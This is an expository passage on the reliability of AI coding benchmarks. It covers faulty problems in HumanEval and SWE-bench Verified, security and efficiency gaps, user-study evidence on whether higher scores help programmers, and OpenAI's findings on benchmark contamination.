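In the one HumanEval problem, number 132, the function receives a string of square brackets and must return `True` if some of them, kept in order, form a properly closed sequence with one pair inside another. The models wrote programs as if the task were the familiar one of checking whether brackets balance, and these programs returned `True` as soon as they found one bracket inside another. On `[[]`, such a program can return `True` even though the outer bracket never closes.

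This failure is clearly the models' fault, but many of the failures on BigCodeBench-Hard are less clear. Sharifloo and colleagues attribute many of them to descriptions that leave out details the tests require, such as particular column names in an output file. They don't count these cases, so we can't tell from their analysis how many of the 114 problems are faulty. The 42 entries for wrong format are the most doubtful, because the method was right and only the form of the answer was wrong. For instance, one LiveCodeBench problem required the text `"23"`, and the models returned the number 23.

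Llama 3.3 70B did best of the six models on BigCodeBench-Hard, with 101 failures against 109 for Claude Sonnet 4. Sharifloo and colleagues suggest that Llama follows the wording more literally. One task asks for a program that goes through every address in a network. Claude skipped two addresses that programmers conventionally leave out, and failed the task. The example is convincing, but a gap of eight problems could easily be chance.

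All but three of the 542 HumanEval and MBPP problems were solved by at least one model, so unless the models had memorized answers, very few of the problems can be impossible.

### What a short function leaves out

The reference solutions in HumanEval average about six lines, and the prompt gives the function's name, its inputs and usually the form of its result. The model doesn't have to find the right file in a large project or decide how to divide the work between functions, and nobody has to modify its code later.

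Code that passes its tests can still be insecure. On BaxBench, a benchmark of web back ends covered in Kadam's review, attacks succeeded on around half of each model's working programs. On SusVibes, which uses real software projects, Kadam found that leading agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks.

HumanEval checks speed only through a time limit. On EffiBench, GPT-4's programs took on average 3.12 times as long to run as human-written solutions. Maintainability is harder to measure, but in SlopCodeBench, agents repeatedly extend their own programs, and in most runs the code became more bloated and worse structured.

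Some of these qualities are related to correctness. Across thirteen current models, Kadam found that more capable ones wrote more secure and more maintainable code, but not more efficient code. A programmer who cares about any of these qualities has to test for it separately.

The tasks are also very short. In one user study that included HumanEval problems, programmers without AI needed 400 seconds per task. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. A model with a time horizon of 24 hours could complete about half of tasks 216 times as long as those in the study. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research and that their abilities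 are getting harder to measure.

A ratio like that somewhat overstates the difference in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, and difficulty rose steadily with length only beyond that range. HumanEval's problems probably fall at the short end of the range.

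### Do better scores help programmers?

In the user study *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether models with higher benchmark scores are more useful to the people working with them. They recruited 263 people and excluded 20 who completed no task or wrote no code for 15 minutes. Of the remaining 243, 80% were computer science students. Each participant had 35 minutes to complete as many tasks as possible. Some had no AI, and the others used one of seven models, which either suggested code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window.

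The 17 tasks included HumanEval problems, data processing and changes to existing code. As in everyday programming, a model didn't see the task unless the participant described it.

Participants with GPT-3.5 finished a task 78 seconds faster on average than those without AI. Those with CodeLlama 34B and GPT-4o were 64 and 60 seconds faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. CodeLlama 7B, the weakest model, saved no time. None of the models significantly changed how many tasks people completed.

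Better scores therefore went with faster work, but not in proportion:

| Chat models compared | Difference in HumanEval score | Difference in speed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 34B against CodeLlama 7B | 19% higher | 22.8% faster (2.8% to 38.7%) |
| GPT-3.5 against CodeLlama 34B | 85% higher | 8.3% faster (11.2% slower to 24.6% faster) |

Users were not significantly faster with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5 either. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that beyond some point, higher benchmark scores may not bring practical benefits. The evidence for this is weak, because each model had only about 25 to 35 users and the two intervals in the table overlap heavily. GPT-4o's users also joined later and were not part of the random assignment.

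Oddly, AI seemed to help least on the problems taken from HumanEval. People with AI took 11.4% longer on these algorithmic tasks, but 26.3% less time on data processing. This may be partly because Mozannar and colleagues made sure that no model could solve all the tasks perfectly, so that participants couldn't just accept every suggestion.

All of these models are now old, and the longest task was meant to take an experienced programmer under 20 minutes. The study can't show how much the difference between 90% and 95% matters to someone who gives an agent a day's work.

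### Do they predict work on real projects?

SWE-bench Verified is closer to that kind of work. It has 500 problems from real Python projects. The model gets a bug report or feature request, along with the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. SWE-bench Pro is a later benchmark of the same kind.

Cai and colleagues give scores on both for 801-30B-A3B and for the released versions of four of the models they had fine-tuned. Here they are next to the HumanEval scores after fine-tuning:

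| Model | HumanEval | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 95.4% | 69.1% | 39.2% |
| 801-30B-A3B | 95.1% | 69.0% | 48.3% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 94.1% | 55.4% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 91.4% | 20.3% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 85.0% | 57.2% | 34.6% |

The first four models rank in the same order on HumanEval and SWE-bench Verified, but their scores span four points on HumanEval and 49 on SWE-bench Verified. Gemma has the lowest HumanEval score by more than six points, yet it beats two of the other models on both project benchmarks.

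Five models are too few for a reliable correlation, and the columns mostly cover different versions of the same models. The HumanEval scores come from lightly fine-tuned versions, but every project score except 801-30B-A3B's comes from a version with its developer's full training.

A separate experiment avoids that mismatch. Cai and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B and 801-30B-A3B on the same software-engineering data and tested both on SWE-bench Pro throughout training. After 1,922 steps, Qwen3 solved 8.8% of the problems and 801-30B-A3B solved 43.4%. After the general fine-tuning, their HumanEval scores had differed by less than four points.

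This is probably because 801-30B-A3B's pre-training included many records of AI agents working on real software tasks. HumanEval scores barely reflect that training.

### Realistic problems have the same faults

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to stop too. Some web pages wrongly say that this decision was about HumanEval. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, faulty problems and contamination, which also affect HumanEval and MBPP.

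OpenAI had tried hard to avoid the first. When it built the benchmark in 2024, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI kept 500. It later audited 138 that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests require one particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% |
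| Tests check for something the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

One test imports a function named `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct fix without that function fails. MBPP's `rearange_string` caused the same trouble. In another problem, the description covers only one of the three bugs that the original programmer fixed together, but the tests check all three.

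The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3, and faults are probably rarer in the rest. It still amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark.

OpenAI tested for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for such leaks.

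The two faults can also combine. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that looked almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests require an option called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it had memorized the option from the project's release notes.

According to Kadam, the leading system had reached 97% on SWE-bench Verified by September 2026. That leaves 15 failures among the 500 problems, so the system must have passed at least 67 of the 82 problems that OpenAI's reviewers had found faulty. It may have guessed what some tests checked for, or it may have remembered the original fixes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

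OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, while admitting that it was "not perfect". OpenAI's check found fewer and milder cases of contamination in that benchmark, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. However, about two thirds of the problems had to be repaired or removed in the revised version.
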